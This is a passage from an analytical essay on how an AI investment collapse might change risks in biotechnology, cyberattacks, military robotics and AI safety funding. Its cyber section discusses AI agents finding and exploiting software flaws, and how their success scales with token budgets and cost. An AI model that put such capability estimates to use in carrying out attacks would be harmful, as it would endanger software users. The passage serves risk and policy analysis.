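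The slump also happened while investment in AI was taking off, so the two industries need not fall together. But in 2000, shares in genetics companies crashed along with internet shares. After an AI collapse, investors who had lost money might cut all their risky investments, or they might move their remaining money into biotech because it looked cheap. If they cut back, laboratories and equipment would become cheaper at the same time as chips, but most legitimate and illegitimate users would also have less money for materials and staff. If they moved into biotech, biology in general would speed up, with most of the money going into medicines.

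A collapse could also weaken defences against biological threats. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab expects £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. If those two companies ran out of money, the lab could lose up to two-thirds of its planned funding.

### A small effect, probably towards slowdown

Compute does not look like the bottleneck in dangerous biology. A novice lacks skill and correct advice, a trained team needs data and laboratory time, and a state that wants chips can usually pay for them. Cheaper compute after a collapse would therefore do little to speed up the field. The collapse would more likely slow the field somewhat, because better general models would arrive later and laboratories would have less money. Either way, the effect is small, and much smaller than that of the models developers have already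 released.

A trial with skilled teams could overturn this claim. If every team had the same models and laboratory, and those with far more compute got much further, then cheap chips would matter. Automated laboratories make that result more likely. If robots did the experiments so fast that computing grew from 10% of a project's time to 80%, tripling the team's compute would make the project about twice as fast instead of 7% faster.

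## Testing the claim for cyberattacks

Progress in biology is limited by experiments, which cheaper chips do little to speed up. Cheap compute could matter much more for cyberattacks, which take place almost entirely on computers. Software can repeat an attempt thousands of times and check immediately whether each one worked. The attempts don't have to exchange results, so an attacker can run them on rented chips in several countries, without the fast networks needed for training an AI model.

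The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested how much extra compute helps AI with different kinds of work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra compute seems to help most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, mathematics and hacking. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget.

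### What repetition buys

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 give 95%. Someone who could afford 100 attempts before a collapse could afford 300 if the price of compute fell to a third. Against a much harder target, where each attempt has a 0.01% chance, the same increase in attempts would raise the chance of success from about 1% to 3%.

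Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose p is 2% for half of all targets and zero for the rest. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts now succeed against 43% of targets and 300 against 50%. Tripling the attempts adds about 7 percentage points instead of 32.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in other fields. On hard mathematics problems, most unsuccessful runs ended well before the budget was used up, because the model kept submitting much the same answer. Splitting a fixed budget into ten separate runs instead of one long run raised success rates by only 3 to 6 percentage points on the mathematics and programming tests, and newer models generally gained less. The paper did not make this comparison for hacking.

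Attempts on a live network can also alert the people who run it. Once they start looking for an intruder, each further attempt is less likely to succeed.

### How success rises with the budget

AISI and the security company Irregular tested AI agents on hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with up to 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at AISI, found that all ten models they tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

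AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. If token prices fell as much as rents, a threefold fall would let the same budget buy three times as many tokens. That is 1.6 doublings, which would add between 8 and 9 points.

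We can also express this gain in months of AI progress. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% time horizon of about two hours on hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Using 20 times as many tokens therefore makes the horizon seven times as long, and at that rate tripling the tokens roughly doubles it. AISI had earlier found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months on a fixed token budget, so a threefold fall in token prices would extend the horizon by as much as nearly five months of progress.

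An attacker would gain those five months at once, then gradually lose them as models improved more slowly. If progress fell to 27–56% of today's rate, as calculated earlier for a company whose compute growth falls sharply, the advantage would be gone in six to eleven months. It would disappear sooner if progress is as fast as AISI's results with larger token budgets suggest. With 50 million tokens, the recent trend was about 60% steeper.

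The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI has said elsewhere that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often that it can't calculate their horizons. The tests are also easier than real attacks. AISI's most realistic tests use simulated company networks, which have no staff or security software to counter the attack and no penalty for setting off an alert. If real defenders stop most long attacks early, a larger budget helps attackers less than these tests suggest.

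### Compute is already cheap for attackers

A run of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, and never more than $60. For somebody attacking one valuable target, saving two-thirds of that hardly matters. Switching models can save far more. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model made the least progress, but on tasks that both it and Claude Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

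Harder targets cost more to attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on web browsers in a closed environment. It succeeded against all six recent versions of Firefox they tried, at about $1,000 of compute each. They also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without success. If the price of compute fell threefold, a success against Firefox would cost about $330. The same $100,000 would buy three times as many attempts on Chrome, but those might all fail too. The researchers think better instructions or a stronger model might succeed against Chrome.

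Preparation was expensive even for Firefox. The team spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, including early tests and building a realistic environment. A less skilled group would probably waste more. Cheap compute would help such a group most during preparation, because the group could afford more mistakes.

AISI and Irregular also found that as the budget per attempt grows, the average cost of a success, counting failed attempts, first falls and then rises. It rises because the extra money goes into attempts that have already gone wrong.

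A better model can solve tasks that a weaker one would fail however many times it ran. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of 100 difficult tasks chosen at random, while GLM-5.3 solved four. If p, the older model's chance of success per attempt, really is zero on these tasks, running it three times as often achieves nothing. The two models came out only about two months apart.

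Cheap compute would therefore matter most to groups that attack many targets at once, because $1,000 per target adds up. But many criminal groups may be short of victims who will pay, rather than compute. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware gangs collected about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than the year before, partly because more victims refused to pay. More break-ins would not make victims more willing to pay, though they would still cause harm.

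### Which models an attacker could run

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI tools in cyberattacks. Attackers who want to avoid a company's monitoring need an open-weight model. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI tested older models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

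Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 comparable to its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected defenders in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. On one test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, but the American government's AI testing centre also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

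The strongest open-weight model overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may be less useful to attackers than it could have been. Its developer, Moonshot, removed hacking material from the model's training text and practice tasks. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Moonshot says it does not want its open-weight models to push hacking ability beyond what already exists.

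Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the reduction was much smaller than the improvement since the previous model, which scored 33%. General programming skill evidently carries over to hacking. Ament and colleagues thought the early results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Lee and Barry published their comparison before Moonshot released the model's files, so the gap may now be smaller than six months.

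### Whether a collapse would freeze the supply

After a collapse, attackers would still have every model that developers had already released. Whether better models followed would depend partly on the cost of improving them. The latest improvements did not need a new base model, which is usually the most expensive part. Zhipu says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro also appears to share its predecessor's base (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A developer that could no longer afford a new base model might still be able to release a model that is better at hacking.

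Post-training still costs money, however. Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning than it had used for Kimi K3. Cheap chips would lower the cost, but a company with little revenue might still be unable to pay it. Nobody knows how long developers can keep improving an old base model.

If closed models stopped improving on the day of a collapse, open-weight models could keep improving for another six months or so just by catching up, which would delay the slowdown for attackers. Added to the six to eleven months above, this delay means that a collapse might leave attackers better off for about 12 to 18 months. If the open-weight developers failed as well, the period would be closer to six months.

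Governments could cut off the supply of open-weight models capable of cyberattacks even if investment held up. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The Indian Express reported that the draft was still open for comment. If the final rules covered open-weight models, Zhipu and Moonshot might have to withhold their best hacking models from users abroad.

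### Giving defenders the same compute

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview let them find more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

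Cheap compute could help either side more, depending on how many of these flaws get fixed. Take a program with a single flaw, which each search finds with a probability of 1%. The defenders search first and fix a share f of what they find. The attacker then makes the same number of searches. If q is the chance that one side finds the flaw, the attacker finds it unfixed with probability

q × (1 − f × q)

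The next table shows what happens when compute becomes three times as cheap and both sides go from 100 searches to 300.

| Share of found flaws that defenders fix in time | Attacker's chance with 100 searches each | Attacker's chance with 300 searches each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 95% |
| 4% | 62% | 91% |
| 50% | 43% | 50% |
| 63% | 38% | 38% |
| 100% | 23% | 5% |

If defenders fix everything they find, cheap compute cuts the attacker's chance of success from 23% to 5%. If they fix less than about 63% of what they find, it helps the attacker. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, and a real program has many flaws, but more searching still protects people only if someone fixes the flaws it finds.

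Repair is currently far behind discovery. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4% have been fixed. The true share may be higher, because some reports are recent and some fixes may not be on the list yet.

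A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Ament and colleagues took advantage of this delay, since Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes before it ships them. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days per version. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyberattacks. Uren (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack is shrinking.

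### What happened to attacks in 2026

2026 offers a rough test of what happens when software flaws become much easier to find. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 of them, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the share attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

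The number of flaws that attackers exploit has roughly doubled, even though the share has held steady. 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, and the same share of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. The count may rise further, because investigators sometimes discover an attack months after it happened.

The same figures show that attackers leave almost 99% of recorded flaws alone. Most of these flaws are probably in software that few people use, or too minor to be worth the trouble. This suggests attackers generally have enough flaws to use, so finding more would not increase attacks in proportion. New discoveries would matter more in the few programs that nearly everyone uses, where an unknown flaw is rare and valuable.

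### Who would pay for the repairs

After a collapse, smaller software companies would be more likely than large ones to cut back on security. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. It can pay for this work from its other businesses, and large customers would leave if it stopped. In a 2024 survey by ISC2, a professional body for security workers, 37% of respondents said their organisation had cut its security budget and 25% reported layoffs in the security team, even though the American economy did well that year.

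Open-source software, which anyone can use and modify for free, is the weakest point. Much of it depends on a few volunteers, and the companies that rely on it often give them nothing. In 2014 researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, a program that protected a large share of the world's websites but received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies then pledged around $3.9 million over three years to support OpenSSL and similar projects. Many of these companies are now spending heavily on AI, and they could easily cancel donations if a collapse left them short of money.

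AI can write many of the fixes, and cheap compute would make that cheaper too. But somebody who knows the program still has to check that a fix works and doesn't break anything else. Volunteers who lost their jobs might have more time for this at first, but less once they had to look for paid work.

Keeping repairs going would not cost a government much. If each of the 4,866 unfixed flaws on Anthropic's list took a skilled person one working day, fixing them all would take about 22 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that would cost $4.4 million, or $22 million if each flaw took a working week. Engineers laid off in a collapse could do some of the work. Finding people the volunteers trust would be harder, since a stranger who offers to help with important software may be an attacker.

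### An early advantage for attackers

Cheaper compute would affect cyberattacks more than biotechnology. A collapse would probably speed up cyberattacks somewhat for the first six to 18 months, because attackers could make more attempts with existing models, while repairs were already far behind and might lose funding. After that, the lack of better models would probably outweigh the cheaper chips, and cyberattacks would advance more slowly than if the boom had continued. The early effect looks modest, since a threefold fall in price is equivalent to only about five months of recent progress and most attackers can already afford the compute they need.

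The first half of this verdict could be reversed if records showed that defenders fixed most AI-discovered flaws within a few weeks, and kept doing so as budgets fell. Cheap compute would then help defenders more than attackers, and a collapse would make software safer from the start.

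## Testing the claim for military robotics

A cyberattack requires little more than computers, but an army that wants more armed drones or ground robots has to build them, and cheap GPUs don't help with most of that work.

### What sets the pace

Small armed drones are cheap and fairly simple. In 2025 Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of them for about $2.6 billion, or about $600 each. In December 2025 the Pentagon began a programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is about $2,900 each. Most of the cost is in motors, batteries, cameras, radios, explosives and assembly labour.

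Some of these parts are hard to get. Drone motors contain strong magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China makes about 90% of such magnets. After China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone. The enemy can also jam radio links, so both sides in Ukraine control many drones through a long optical fibre, which jammers can't affect.

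Another way to counter jamming is to give the drone a computer that can finish an attack after the drone loses contact with its operator. A server with eight H100s can't fly on a small drone, because it weighs about 130 kilograms and uses as much power as several houses, but Nvidia also makes boards for robots that weigh well under a kilogram. The smallest of these boards use 7–25 watts and cost a few hundred dollars.

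| What drones and robots need | What a halt in data-centre building would release |
|---|---|
| Motors | Very little |
| Batteries | Some factory capacity, though data centres use heavy cells and drones need light ones |
| Radio links | No radios, but possibly cheaper optical fibre |
| Small on-board chips | Cheaper memory, which the AI boom has made scarce |
| Control software | GPUs to train it, and programmers |
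| Factories | Builders and electricians, but no assembly lines |
| Field testing | Nothing |
| Government orders | Nothing, and a recession would cut tax revenue |

Left-over GPUs would help most with control software, but training it can take very little compute. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich presented a racing drone that won 15 of its 25 races against human champions. It had learned to fly in simulation in about 50 minutes, on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Another Zurich group, working with Nvidia, needed about 20 minutes on a single GPU to teach a simulated four-legged robot to cross rough ground. A drone maker that used 100,000 H100-hours would save only $200,000 if the rent fell from $3 to $1 an hour, enough to buy about 70 drones at the American price.

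A ground robot that could follow spoken orders in an unfamiliar building would need a much larger model, so cheap compute would matter more. But its developers would also need recordings of robots doing that kind of work, which are scarce and slow to collect.

Factories, testing and orders hold armies back more than the price of chips does. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* identifies limited industrial capacity, slow purchasing of new technology and slow changes in training as obstacles. The committee wants funding to rise steadily and thinks that one-off payments alone won't solve these problems. Cheaper chips would not have fixed the problems of Replicator, an earlier American programme that started in 2023 with the aim of fielding huge numbers of expendable drones. By 2025 it was struggling because it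 had neither steady funding nor a permanent home in the Pentagon, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

An army that urgently wants robots can acquire them very fast. According to P. W. Singer's *Wired for War*, the American force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no ground robots, but it had 150 by the end of 2004 and about 5,000 by the end of 2006. The army's need to deal with roadside bombs explains this growth much better than a surplus of programmers after the recent dot-com crash.

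The Pentagon's current plans also put hardware and supply first. For the 2027 financial year it has asked Congress for $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name, divides the money as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
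- $13.5 billion to move and supply the machines in wartime
- $4.5 billion for software and controls that let them work together
- $4.3 billion for staff, exercises and upkeep

Software gets about 8% of the total. If a third of that went to compute and the price of compute fell by two-thirds, the Pentagon would save $1 billion, less than 2% of the total. The same document includes a $48.7 billion request for critical minerals, including rare earths and battery materials, although these would supply the whole arsenal, not just drones.

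### The turn to defence contracts

A collapse could also speed up military AI if AI companies that run short of private money turn to the Pentagon, which Chatham House describes as one possible future. Chatham House also expects companies to lay off staff and raise prices. The scenario would speed up autonomous weapons only if the government had enough money to keep these companies going and the companies spent it on weapons.

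Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI won contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The companies had to compete for individual orders under them, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including fighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

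Anthropic then fell out with the Pentagon over their contract. Anthropic wanted it to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes". In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed it to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's models. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a California court overturned one of these decisions in August and an appeal court in Washington upheld the other in September. In November Anthropic was still asking the full appeal court to rehear the case.

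The Pentagon quickly found replacements for Anthropic. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 8 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). By September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

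Most of this work is only loosely related to robotics. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes the agreements as covering analysis, logistics and large-scale data processing. Several of the companies have said nobody will use their technology for autonomous weapons, though it is unclear how they could enforce this on a classified network. Faster analysis can still help an army choose targets more quickly, so the work may be dangerous even if it doesn't produce better drones.

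A collapse could weaken the companies' power to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million of annual revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to Reuters' summary of the court filings, carried by The Standard as *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. It could afford that loss because its total revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. A company that was running out of money might accept terms it would have rejected during the boom. Military work can also drive away civilian customers. ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295% the day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, according to Quartz. That risk would deter a company less once many of its civilian customers had already left.

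### How much of a lost $100 billion defence could replace

Autonomous weapons budgets are growing fast but still small compared with civilian AI revenue. For 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment, according to DefenseScoop (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

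The $53.6 billion request for 2027 is larger than most countries' entire military budgets, but Congress may not approve it because it depends on a special budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) called the bill's prospects tenuous in October. The Pentagon's regular budget request contains only $1 billion for the group in charge of the drone programme, according to Breaking Defense (2026). MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate committee has since proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone equipment through the regular budget. The final sum could be higher, because the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if the special bill fails.

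China does not publish a budget for autonomous weapons. Its total official defence budget was about $250 billion in 2025, and even a tenth of that would be less than OpenAI and Anthropic earn in a quarter. The European Union's defence research fund has about €1 billion a year to cover all military technology. Britain has promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems over about five years. European governments also buy drones with money from their national budgets, but American AI companies would probably get little of it, since one aim of the spending is to depend less on America.

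OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A loss of $100 billion a year would wipe out almost all of that. The following table compares such a loss with the American military money that might reach AI companies.

| Source of military money | Billions of dollars | Share of a lost $100 billion |
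|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's drone money, if 8% goes to software | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| The four contracts of 2025, at their upper limit | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| Pentagon's request for drone software and other AI projects | 7.4 | 7% |
| The same, plus all the government-owned AI infrastructure it wants | 53.4 | 53% |

The figures are high estimates because they assume that AI companies would get all of this money within a year. The drone request covers several years, and contractors such as Palantir and Anduril would compete for it. Defence could probably replace 1–7% of the loss. By comparison, OpenAI alone had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

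The last row depends on the Pentagon's request for $46 billion to build data centres and computing equipment for the government. Most of the money would go to chipmakers, builders and cloud companies, and the request is part of a one-off package. But if Congress approved the money during a collapse, the Pentagon could become one of the biggest buyers of left-over chips. If those chips sold for a third of their former price, the Pentagon could buy up to three times as much compute as it had planned.

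The Pentagon might struggle to use all of that compute. One American official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Claude. The official could not build AI agents on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform or connect it to an inbox, and more chips would not remove those restrictions.

Boeing's experience after 2001 suggests how far defence work can make up for lost civilian sales in favourable conditions. Airlines cut their orders after the September 11 attacks, and Boeing's revenue from commercial aircraft fell from about $35 billion in 2001 to $22 billion in 2003. Meanwhile, its defence and space revenue rose from about $23 billion to $27 billion, offsetting roughly a third of the loss. Boeing was already one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were pushing up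 military spending.

AI companies would start from a much weaker position. Before the dispute, Anthropic expected a little over $500 million a year in public-sector revenue, less than 1% of its total revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even if it had tripled that business, civilian customers would have had to pay for nearly all its research.

### Robotics companies would lose investors too

The same collapse could reduce funding for companies that build military robots. Start-ups often pay for prototypes and factories before a government has ordered anything. Anduril, the best-known American defence start-up, raised $2.5 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $1 billion of its own money on a weapons factory in Ohio. Founders Fund, which led that investment, has also invested in OpenAI. An investor who had lost heavily on AI companies would have less to spend on drones. Anduril could probably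 carry on because it has large government contracts, but smaller companies still waiting for a first order might not survive.

Some investors might put more money into defence because governments keep buying weapons in a recession. Companies with firm orders would benefit most, but funding for American drone programmes has been so irregular that a young company can't count on orders from them.

China's stock market gives an early indication of what might happen. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst*, a Reuters report from October 2026 carried by The Indian Express, reports that the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese AI and chip companies, fell 40% in less than four months, losing about $480 billion in market value. Shares in Unitree, one of the world's largest makers of humanoid and four-legged robots, halved after they began trading in August. Unitree says it does not sell to armies,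 but the Chinese army has displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that closely resemble its products.

Unitree kept the money it had raised before its shares fell. It raised about $900 million by selling shares at 150.80 yuan each, according to Outlook Business' *Unitree IPO Stokes Fear That China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Is A Bubble*. The shares closed at 845 yuan on the first day, so even after halving they were worth more than twice the original price. Unitree's quarterly revenue was still 70% higher than a year earlier, though its profit had fallen, according to Daily Pakistan's *China’s $480 Billion AI Bubble Burst raises alarm for Global Tech*.

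Robot makers that have not yet listed are in more trouble. A Hong Kong fund manager told Reuters that the fall would stop many companies from listing. Chinese regulators had already told some banks informally that makers of humanoid robots should show steady revenue, shrinking losses or real innovation before they list. The Straits Times' *China robot maker Unitree’s post-listing slump sparks bubble fears* reports that many robot makers spend heavily on research but have no commercial orders in sight. They may have to shrink or merge unless the state supports them.

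This is weak evidence about a collapse, because share prices fell while investment in AI continued elsewhere. Traders also blamed the fall on tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment. So far there is no sign that the fall has sped up military work. If Chinese robot makers start closing in 2027, it will be worth checking whether the army or its suppliers take over their staff and factories.

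### Probably slower, but with fewer restrictions

A collapse would probably slow military robotics a little. The field mostly lacks parts, factories, testing and steady orders, but a collapse would free up GPUs and programmers. It would also scare off some of the investors who pay for new designs. It would barely affect a large military with firm orders, or a small armed group that can already buy drones for a few hundred dollars each and download free software to fly them. Military analysis and planning could speed up if the Pentagon bought a lot of cheap compute, and AI companies that needed the money might drop their limits on how armies use their models.

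A field test in which compute made a large difference would be the best reason to change this verdict. Two teams would start with the same drones, batteries, cameras and training data, but one would train its software with ten times as much compute. If that team's drones found and hit far more targets under jamming, software would be a more important bottleneck than it now appears, and cheap GPUs could speed up military robotics considerably.

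## Judging how a collapse would change safety work and regulation

A shortage of money could weaken safeguards besides the limits on military use. The danger from AI depends on what it can do and on how well people restrain it, so the danger could grow even while progress slowed.

A rough calculation shows how much safeguards would have to weaken to offset the benefit of slower progress. Suppose the harm from new capabilities is proportional to how fast they arrive multiplied by how often safeguards fail. If capability advanced at 27–56% of today's rate, as estimated earlier, safeguards would have to fail 1.8 to 3.7 times as often for harm to match today's level. For example, if safeguards now stop 95% of dangerous requests (an invented figure), that share would have to fall to 91% at the faster pace or 81% at the slower one.

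### Donors who own AI shares

In 2024 Todd warned that a crash would hurt AI safety groups because many of their donors own AI shares. These groups have since come to rely on far more money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders. Their grants for 2025 add up to about $570 million and their expected grants for 2026 to about $1.85 billion, though the list counts some money twice. Five of them show where the money comes from:

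| Funder | 2025, millions of dollars | Expected in 2026 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none of them from major AI companies |
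| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Moskovitz |

Moskovitz pays for most of the first row and nearly half of the last. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* calls a single dominant funder a "single point of failure" and cites the damage done in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and its charitable foundation collapsed with it.

Moskovitz and Tuna could probably keep giving after a crash. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and their foundation at about $10 billion. Their stake in Anthropic was worth only an estimated $500 million in November 2025, though its value has since risen several-fold. Most of the fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, whose shares would also fall in an AI collapse. In 2022, Meta's shares fell by almost two-thirds, and Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy,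 cut that year's planned grants to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million. If the couple lost half their money now, they could still pay for ten years of AI safety grants at the 2026 rate, provided they gave to nothing else.

The OpenAI Foundation is much more exposed. OpenAI points out in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation's stake will be worth more the better the company does. The stake will also be worth less if the company does worse.

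The largest sum at risk has not been donated yet. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's recent stock-market listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a collapse before then would shrink what they could donate. Even if Anthropic lost 90% of its value, the founders' promised shares would still be worth $11 billion, more than Coefficient has given to all causes since 2014. But much of the money may go to causes other than safety work, such as global health, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that nobody is forced to keep such a pledge.

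If total funding fell by two-thirds, it would return to roughly its 2025 level. The field survived on that, but groups that have hired staff for much larger budgets would have to lay people off. Multi-year funding gives some groups protection. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three years and the safety laboratory Redwood Research more than $70 million over two. Cheaper compute would also let research grants buy more.

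Todd found some consolation in the timing, since safety funding would shrink just as AI progress slowed and the work became less urgent. That seems right for frontier AI but not for cyberattacks, because attackers would gain most in the first six to 18 months, just when donors felt poorest.

A crash might also make donors more independent. Transformer reports a worry that people who own AI shares will avoid funding groups that want to restrict AI companies. If the shares lost most of their value, these donors would have less reason to avoid such groups, but they would also have less money to give.

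### Safety teams in companies short of money

Donors can't replace all of AI companies' safety spending, because some safety research requires access to unreleased models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. If that week was typical, the company spent at most about $360 million on compute for safety in the first half of 2026. If its research budget halved, it would have to raise the share to 12% to do the same amount of safety work. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the returns on safety spending are unclear and that safety competes with compute and staff for limited funds.

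Companies in other industries tend to cut safety when money is short. The economists Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found that American workers suffered more injuries when their employers had more debt or lost cash flow, and fewer when they received extra cash. The economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among small carriers. Employers pay for at least part of the harm when a worker is injured, but AI accidents may mostly hurt people outside the company, so an AI company could have even less reason to protect its safety budget.

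The evidence from technology companies is less clear. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, partly with borrowed money, the company cut its trust-and-safety staff by about 30% and its safety engineers by 80%, according to figures it gave Australia's internet regulator. But Musk also disliked much of their work. Microsoft dissolved an AI ethics team during its layoffs of early 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI and was not short of money. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, then disbanded the team in 2024, during the boom. So a collapse would probably shrink safety teams, but continued investment wouldn't guarantee their survival.

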